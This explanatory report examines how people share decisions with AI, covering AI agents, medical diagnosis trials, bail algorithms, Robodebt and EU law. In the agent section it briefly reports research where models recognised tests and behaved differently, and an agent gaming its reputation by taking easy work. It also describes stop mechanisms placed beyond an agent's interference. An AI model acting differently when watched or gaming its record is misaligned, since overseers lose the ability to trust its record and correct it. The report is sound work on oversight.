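Requiring a person's approval is not enough to prevent mistakes either. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats, not on identifying false alarms. The crew controlled the decision to fire, but they were poorly prepared to notice the system's error.

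The definition is weak as a practical test because it does not specify how much the commander has to understand, or whose reasons count when the commander, the designers and the government disagree. It will also not satisfy people who think a machine should never choose whom to kill, however well it follows human reasons. But it explains why adding an approval button may achieve little, and it directs attention to training and design, which people can change before anyone is in danger.

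### Delegating work to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and every mistake spoils the result, it will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 60% of the time. Asking a person to approve all 50 steps would catch some of the mistakes but take away much of the benefit of using an agent.

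*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes matching the degree of control to the task. An agent can draft an email freely, since the user can delete the draft, but sending the email or deleting a database needs stricter control. The paper also suggests that people delegate only work whose results someone can check. If a result is too hard to check, the system should divide the task into smaller parts until each one can be checked. This works better for programming, where tests can check each part, than for strategy, where a plan may be bad even if every part looks sensible.

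The routing rule supports their emphasis on reversibility. If a user can undo a mistake for €30, a review costs €20 and the reviewer errs 10% of the time, the agent should go ahead whenever its confidence is above about 0.23, which is nearly always. For costly, irreversible steps, the bank's rule seemed to favour whichever was more accurate, the agent or the person. But approving an agent's action differs from deciding a case alone, because a harmful action goes ahead only if both the agent and the person get it wrong.

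Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, and a person wrongly approves 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones:

harmful actions carried out = 5% × 10% = 0.5%

good actions blocked = 95% × 10% = 9.5%

Requiring the person's approval cuts harmful actions from 5% to 0.5%, even though the person is less accurate than the agent. It also blocks many good actions. That is acceptable when a delay does little harm, as is usually true before deleting a database, but it would be unacceptable for a collision warning. The benefit shrinks if the person tends to miss the same harmful actions as the agent, or approves without looking.

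Agents can hire other agents, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. An agent has no money of its own, so accepting liability would mean something only if a company or an insurer had to pay for any harm. Tomašev and colleagues also want each agent to pass on only the permissions that the next one needs. They warn against the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a situation in which people with little control take the blame. Having such a person in the chain would do little to satisfy the tracing condition.

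### Autonomy earned by record

Users could give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, which Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority. A new agent might need approval for every purchase above €50, while one with a long record might spend €5,000 alone. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up after a meeting in May, contains similar guidance on agents. It calls for human decisions at set points that depend on how risky an action is and how easily someone can reverse it. Organisations can then relax these requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

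The higher the stakes, the longer the record has to be. If an agent completes 300 similar tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. That upper limit comes from a rule of thumb, which is to divide 3 by the number of tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. A company could collect that many for sorting invoices, but not for negotiating mergers.

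As with the archivist's AI, a record also loses value if the tasks change or the company updates the system. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk work. They also cite research in which models recognised tests and behaved differently in them, so a record collected under close supervision would be a poor guide to how a model behaves without it.

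When an agent is given autonomy in stages, people need a way to take it back. The Singapore guidance says that people must be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent, and that the mechanism for doing so should be separate from the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot interfere with it. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, so the guidance also recommends ways to reverse its actions.

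### How approving wears people down

Such arrangements assume that people will carefully review whatever an agent sends them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people often cannot, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent has to follow its plan, reasoning, choice of tools and results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. The same person is usually also trying to get a job done with the agent's help. After many requests for permission, people start to approve them without paying attention, which developers call approval fatigue.

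Mitchell and colleagues argue that people develop approval fatigue in the short term and lose the skills they need for oversight in the long term. Several AI companies have reported approval fatigue among users, but studies of deskilling support the long-term effect less firmly.

They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train on it. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries that leave out awkward details, which would make careful review even harder. This risk is plausible but not an observed result. Sharma and colleagues found mixed evidence on a similar risk.

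Making review more demanding does not solve the problem by itself. Tomašev and colleagues recommend "cognitive friction", such as asking people to justify an approval, but warn that too many requests lead people to approve by habit. They therefore want friction only where uncertainty or stakes are high. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes at once, so that the person can see how they fit together. Programs could check beforehand anything that needs no judgement, such as whether the agent has stayed within its budget.

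Anthropic's data on its coding agent show that experienced users let it act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. They seem to save effort by moving from in the loop, where they approve each action, to on the loop, where they monitor the agent and step in when needed. This may be a sensible use of their attention if they interrupt at the right moments, but data on how often they interrupt can't show whether they do.

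Being able to interrupt is also of little use to someone who does not know what is happening. Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and concluded in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an overseer needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to change its behaviour, and step in before a small error spreads. They argue that users cannot create these conditions alone, so the companies that build and deploy agents must share the work.

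An employer can change the job as well as the software. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work passes, since a programmer facing a deadline has a strong reason to approve the code.

Employers can plant known errors in an agent's output to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her detection rate is about 60%, although with so few errors the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Planted errors may also keep people alert by giving them something to find. But they only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and if managers use the scores to judge staff, reviewers may start rejecting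 good work to protect themselves.

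## What happens when doctors share decisions with AI?

An AI can advise a doctor who then decides, draft an assessment for the doctor to approve, sort cases before a doctor sees them, or act alone within set limits. Health services already use several of these arrangements, and researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials. How much a doctor can gain from an AI depends partly on how well the AI diagnoses by itself, which Microsoft measured in a study published in *Science* in October 2026.

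### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes language models act as a panel of doctors discussing a case. It decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, considers the results and orders more if necessary, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The test comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. A doctor or an AI must request each piece of information and decide when to settle on a diagnosis. Microsoft has since added a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

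| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

An earlier version of the study, in which MAI-DxO scored 85.5% and 21 doctors scored 20%, drew criticism because the doctors could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) called these the core resources of medical practice. In the new study, textbooks and online references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, but MAI-DxO was still 47 points ahead. Microsoft again compared it only with doctors working alone, although a hospital would normally send such puzzling cases to specialists or a team.

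Simulated cases also leave out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. Every journal case has a diagnosis that somebody eventually found, and most are unusual, while many people who visit a family doctor have a minor illness or nothing wrong. An AI that did well on the journal cases might order too many tests for these patients. The simulated patient's answers come from a written case in which a doctor has already picked out the important facts. A real patient may forget to mention a medicine, or describe the same pain differently to two people. A simulation also cannot show whether the patient would have received better treatment or recovered.

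Testing an AI on real patients' records avoids some of these problems. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes such a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. But an AI that reads records still depends on what the staff noticed and wrote down. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess the same patients independently.

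### Advice to doctors

The best-known trial of AI advice found almost no benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded marks for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

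The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points more than the physicians without it. That estimate comes from only three runs on six cases, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The comparison also favoured GPT-4 because the researchers had refined the prompt they gave it, while the physicians who used it wrote their own.

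Trials from 2026 have been more encouraging. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 doctors, most of them French kidney specialists. Some diagnosed difficult written cases without AI. The others gave their own answers first, then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Each doctor could name up to three diagnoses per case, and the right one was among them in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

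The doctors lost most of the remaining benefit by rejecting good advice. They first got 178 answers wrong that GPT-5 got right, and they corrected only 85 of them. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion. But the 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 was also right and so could not have misled the doctor, which weakens this as evidence against over-reliance.

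Before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, doctors in the AI group got 25.4% of answers right, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. This may be chance, or they may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. The 20-point difference between the groups' final scores is therefore a better estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

### An assistant that listens

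Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an AI assistant that listens during a consultation and displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to try. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, and used the assistant in 140 of them, chosen at random. After statistical adjustment, the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. For the doctor's first choice alone, the difference could have been due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes it.

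The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could estimate how often a doctor would have made the same mistake anyway. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. So most of the shared mistakes would probably have happened without the assistant. The 17-point difference may be due to over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the data are compatible with no effect or one twice as large.

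Doctors gained 44 points from the assistant on the hardest quarter of the cases and did 8 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. This pattern may not be reliable enough to justify turning the assistant off for simple cases, because the researchers classed a case as hard if doctors without AI had got it wrong, and each case had only about three unaided attempts. Some cases will have looked hard because those doctors were unlucky, and the assistant would seem to help with them even if it did nothing. The same problem could make it look harmful on easy cases.

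### Why some trials found a benefit

Another trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, used a version of GPT-4 that its designers had instructed to collaborate with doctors. Bentegeac and colleagues report its results, which make a useful comparison with those of the 2024 trial:

| Trial | Other resources | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Yes | 74% | 76% | 92% |
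| *From Tool to Teammate* | Yes | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | No | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | No | 62% | 75% | No clear difference from doctors |

The first two rows show marks for reasoning and the other two show how often doctors included the right diagnosis, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

The gains were largest in the trials that did not let doctors look things up, perhaps because an AI has less to add when they can. But *From Tool to Teammate* found a gain even over doctors with conventional resources. It used GPT-4, as the 2024 trial did, so a stronger model cannot explain why the two results differed. The way the AI presents its advice probably matters, since doctors in the 2024 trial had to decide what to ask, while the later systems guided the exchange or simply showed their suggestions.

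Training may help too. Bentegeac and colleagues describe a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors took a course on using AI. Those with a language model then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. No trial has varied all these factors separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

In the first three trials in the table, the AI did better alone than doctors did with its help. Hospitals would get more accurate diagnoses by leaving the doctor out if real patients were like written cases, but written cases remove much of the private information a doctor can add, such as how ill a patient looks. A review that Bentegeac and colleagues cite found that language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced. Many of those comparisons used older models,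 so the share may have risen since.

### Drafts for a doctor to approve

A cardiology trial came closer to having an AI write the first draft. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 real patients who might have an inherited disease of the heart muscle. Google's medical system AMIE filled in an assessment form for each patient. One general cardiologist then completed the form with access to AMIE's version, and could question AMIE in a chat, while another completed it without AMIE. Nine cardiologists took part. Specialists in these diseases compared each pair of forms without knowing which was which:

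| Specialists' judgement | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (20.6% were ties) | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The cardiologists with AMIE did better at planning treatment and further tests, but the specialists saw no clear difference in the diagnoses. Some of the advantage may come from longer, more thorough answers, although the specialists criticised some of these for excessive detail. The specialists judged the quality of the forms, so the trial could not show whether patients would have lived longer.

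The trial also shows the kinds of errors a doctor has to catch before approving a draft. In one case AMIE reported an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, two measurements of the heart's pumping strength disagreed, and AMIE treated the disagreement as an error. The patient had received treatment between the two scans, but AMIE did not have the dates. The cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. The true rate could be higher, because they could report only what they noticed.

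### Sorting mammograms

The strongest evidence for sharing medical work with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial, an AI estimated each scan's risk, sent it to one or two radiologists accordingly, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to normal double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

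The arrangement cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, though at least one radiologist still read every scan. If workload means the number of readings, every 100 scans needed about 112 readings instead of 200, so roughly 88 scans went to one radiologist and 12 to two.

The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), added results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that came to light before the next round or within two years. Sánchez gives the main figures from the trial's successive reports:

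| | With AI | Normal double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found:

sensitivity with AI = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

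The AI therefore saved a great deal of work, with no sign that radiologists missed more cancers. They may have missed fewer, but the difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

Per 100,000 women, screening with AI found about 140 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 21, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early will have helped some women, but others may have had surgery for a cancer that would never have made them ill. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it raises the measured sensitivity even though it harms patients. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

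Radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's marks, so they could have been misled by them, as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were. But MASAI's results already include any such mistakes, because the trial measured what happened to real women when radiologists and the AI worked together. This makes it better evidence than a test of the AI or the radiologists alone.

### AI acting alone

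AI has worked without a doctor on some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It met the targets agreed for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with no specialist checking its answers at the time. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a system this accurate will miss about 26 of them and send about 74 healthy people to a specialist. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, but a missed patient may lose sight before the next screening.

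Utah has gone further by letting an AI renew prescriptions. Since January 2026, residents have been able to request a renewal from Doctronic's chatbot. It confirms who they are, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send the renewal to a pharmacy or, if something needs more attention, pass the patient to a doctor.

Utah is the first American state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to Constantin (2026) in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. In July, however, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although Doctronic expected to automate the process fully soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The programme was therefore still closer to having AI draft renewals for doctors to approve. In October, Yesil (2026), in *Utah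 Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, wrote that the programme was continuing and described it as a response to a shortage of clinicians.

Utah could let AI renew prescriptions because its "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive laws for promising technology. Five AI specialists oversee the programme, none of them doctors. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt it because renewed medicines can have side effects or interact with other drugs. The board's head, Alan Smith, said its members had learned of the programme from the news. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing medical AI services.

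Prescription renewals may suit automation because a doctor has already chosen the drug and a patient who runs out may come to harm, but the chatbot also has to notice when the old prescription is no longer right. For example, a patient whose kidneys have weakened since the last blood test may need a smaller dose without feeling any different. Even if doctors checked 1,000 renewals during the review phase and found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still plausibly be 0.3%, or 300 in every 100,000. Their approval would also show only that the renewals looked safe, so Utah would have to follow patients afterwards to find out whether they were.

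### Who answers for an error

When a doctor works alone, a harmed patient usually knows who made the decision. Sánchez notes that with AI, responsibility is spread among the developer, the hospital that chose the system and the person using it. How it is spread depends on how the doctor and the AI share the decision.

If an AI only advises, the doctor still makes the decision and is usually held responsible for it. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that American law gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm standard treatment. A doctor who departs from the standard on an AI's advice takes a legal risk, even if the AI is usually right.

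Rejecting the advice can be legally risky too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 Americans to act as jurors in imaginary cases where a patient was harmed. The participants judged doctors more leniently for accepting an AI's advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended nonstandard treatment, rejecting its advice gave doctors no similar protection.

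A doctor who signs an AI's draft is responsible for all of it, including any findings the AI invented. This is fair if the doctor has time to check the draft against the records. If a company gives one doctor hundreds of renewals to approve in a day, the doctor risks becoming what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for the failures of an automated system they had little control over.

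Sorting is harder to fit into this account. Suppose an AI rates a scan as low risk, and the only radiologist who reads it misses a tumour that a second might have seen. The radiologist made the mistake, but the screening programme chose to use a single reader, which may have been a good choice for women as a group. The patient could reasonably expect the programme to compensate her, whether or not the radiologist was careless.

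When an AI acts alone, no doctor has made the decision. The American Medical Association says developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures and wrong diagnoses. This makes the people best able to fix the system pay for its errors, but it also gives them a reason to refuse difficult patients. A 2024 European Union directive treats software as a product, so patients can claim compensation from the maker of a defective AI sold from 9 December 2026. They still have to show that it was defective, and a system that misses 13% of cases may be working as its maker promised.

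### What patients want

Patients' preferences depend on what the AI would do. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,000 American adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, but 65% would want AI used in their skin cancer screening. Only 31% would want it to help choose their pain treatment after surgery. More people expected AI to reduce medical mistakes than to increase them, but 57% thought it would harm the relationship between patients and doctors. Many people thus seemed to object to AI for reasons other than accuracy.

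One reason patients resist medical AI is that they believe a machine will treat them like everyone else. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people were less willing to use medical care from a machine than from a person, especially if they saw themselves as unusual. The resistance disappeared when the machine supported a doctor who made the decision.

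These answers date from before most people had asked a chatbot about their health, so attitudes may have changed. Pew also did not mention waiting times in its question. A patient who prefers a doctor to an AI when both are available may choose the AI if the doctor's next appointment is three months away.

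## What happens when courts and public offices share decisions with AI?

A defendant who distrusts a court's AI cannot choose another judge, and a person on benefits cannot choose another welfare office, whereas a patient can often go to another clinic. Mistakes can also be harder to discover than in medicine. A missed tumour will usually grow until somebody finds it, but nobody learns whether a man held in jail would have come back for his trial.

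### Predicting who will return to court

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the records of several hundred thousand New York City defendants. It used the defendant's age, current charge, criminal record and any missed court dates, but not race.

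Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. In a simulation, the algorithm could either cut missed court dates by about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jail about 42% fewer people with no rise in missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that the judges were treating noise as useful information, much as the people Dawes described had done when predicting students' grades.

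### The missing outcomes

The records show who missed court only among the people judges released. Judges don't release people at random, and they may notice things the records leave out, so the people they released may differ from those they detained even when their records look the same.

Suppose 100 young men have identical records. The judge releases the 60 whose families have come to court, and 12 of them, or 20%, later miss their court date. An algorithm that uses only the records would predict that 20% of the other 40, or 8 men, would also miss court if released. If men without family support miss court twice as often, the true figure is 16, and the algorithm would overestimate the benefit of releasing them.

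Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm can choose the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved because the lenient judge released them, and can compare them with the 80 the strict judge released. The algorithm did better than the stricter judges on this test too.

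The test works only for policies that jail more people. Both main estimates also involve releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed, so they depend on assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released. The estimated gains are therefore less certain than the finding that judges released many high-risk people.

Judges may also care about things that the algorithm did not predict, such as whether a defendant will lose a job while in jail or might attack someone. In the simulations, following the algorithm could reduce every type of crime the researchers examined while jailing fewer Black and Hispanic defendants. But the simulations assume that someone follows the algorithm, and most courts give a score to a judge who can ignore it.

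### What judges do with the scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of drug and property crimes. Its legislature wanted to keep the 25% least likely to reoffend out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less as time passed.

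Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more often. A judge may know this and still think a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime. Counting every such decision as a failed prediction would make judges look worse at predicting than they are. A more accurate score cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about the purpose of sentencing.

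Bail decisions make it easier to see whether judges overrule a score for good reasons, because the law gives these decisions a narrower aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared judges' decisions with those of an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. The shares need to match because a judge who releases more people will normally see more of them miss court, even if she is good at telling who is risky. Suppose she releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 miss court. Her exceptions made the decisions less accurate if 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have missed court, and more accurate if 16 would have.

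By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their exceptions were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, and to react less strongly to striking events.

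A court could try to let only these judges overrule the score. It would need a long and current record of each judge's decisions to tell skill from luck. Defendants might also object that their right to an exception depended on which judge they got.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history. Seeing the score made little difference to the judge's decisions overall. A second analysis of the experiment, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025), found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score or a language model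 would have made them less accurate.

This seems to contradict the New York result, perhaps because the Wisconsin score is much simpler than the New York algorithm, or because judges in one county are better than those in another. A court therefore cannot assume that a result from elsewhere applies to its own judges and software. Random assignment gives stronger evidence about the effect of showing a score than about what would happen without a judge, because researchers still cannot see what each defendant would have done under a different decision.

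### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare payments, shows that an automated process can harm people even when many of them know something is wrong. It began in 2015 and used simple arithmetic, not AI.

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and earning more reduced their payment. The tax office had only each person's total earnings over a longer period, usually a year. When the two records seemed inconsistent, the welfare agency running the scheme asked the person to explain. If they did not reply or could not provide evidence, the agency often spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights.

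Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and received benefits for the second half. She correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits. The government would then claim that she owed it money.

Before Robodebt, an officer normally looked into a discrepancy and could ask the employer for details. The new scheme left this work to the recipient, and the number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. By the time the scheme ended in 2019, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had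 taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

Several groups were in a position to object:

- **Recipients** could dispute a debt, but they often needed payslips from years earlier. Some never received the first letter because it went to an old address. Many people assumed that the government's figures must be right, and paid.
- **Front-line staff** could see that averaging produced false debts. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department about the errors in 2017, but staff like her had no power to stop the scheme.
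- **Government lawyers** had warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law. Officials later told the cabinet that the scheme needed no new legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.
- **Tribunal members** could cancel individual debts. Terry Carney ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the case never reached a level where a public ruling might have affected everyone else.

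Many of these people objected, but their objections reached nobody who was both able and willing to stop the scheme until recipients went to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the debt of the first woman to sue, Madeleine Masterton, before a judge could rule on it. In November 2019 it conceded in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, that her debt had been unlawful.

A modern AI system might have estimated people's fortnightly earnings much more accurately and so produced fewer false debts, but the government would still have had no legal right to demand money based on an estimate. Better accuracy could even have delayed the challenge, since fewer people would have had an obvious reason to complain.

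### What the law requires in December 2026

Two European Union (EU) laws deal most directly with human involvement in automated decisions. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A decision may be fully automated if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

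Courts have read the word "solely" strictly, and a human signature does not always take a decision outside the article. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case about four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after the company's software flagged them for fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement. Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. In a German credit-scoring case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

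The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. A company could then argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. According to a European Trade Union Institute study that Turki reports, this would have strengthened Uber's case. An early draft from the EU's member states appeared to drop this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two must then negotiate, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

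The newer rule, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in policing, courts and decisions about public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system. A related article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

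These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. For stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Some systems built into other products have until 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready.

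A European scheme that used the same arithmetic as Robodebt would probably fall outside Article 14, because the AI Act generally does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to simple software as well as AI, but a government can pass a law that authorises the automated decision if the law includes safeguards.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the mistaken assumption that people will notice and correct an algorithm's errors. Experiments suggest that people usually cannot do this reliably, and the policies do not make them any better at it.

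Green also criticizes the rules for making flawed systems easier to adopt. A welfare office can answer doubts about its software by saying that an official makes every final decision, even if the official has two minutes per case and nearly always agrees with the software. The public then worries less about whether the office should use the software at all, and the vendor can say that its product only gives advice.

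The bail research supports Green's first point for most judges, but the 10% who succeeded show that the task is possible for some. His second point, about how agencies and vendors behave, is harder to test. An office that promises human review might have bought the same software anyway, and some reviews do help. But if nobody has measured whether reviewers catch errors, a promise of review gives the public little reason to feel safe.

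Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This would slow down good systems as well as bad ones, and delaying a good system does real harm if the existing officials are making many mistakes.

### The moral crumple zone

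The person who reviews a system's decisions may also be blamed when the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming whoever was nearest to an accident can protect the system and the company behind it.

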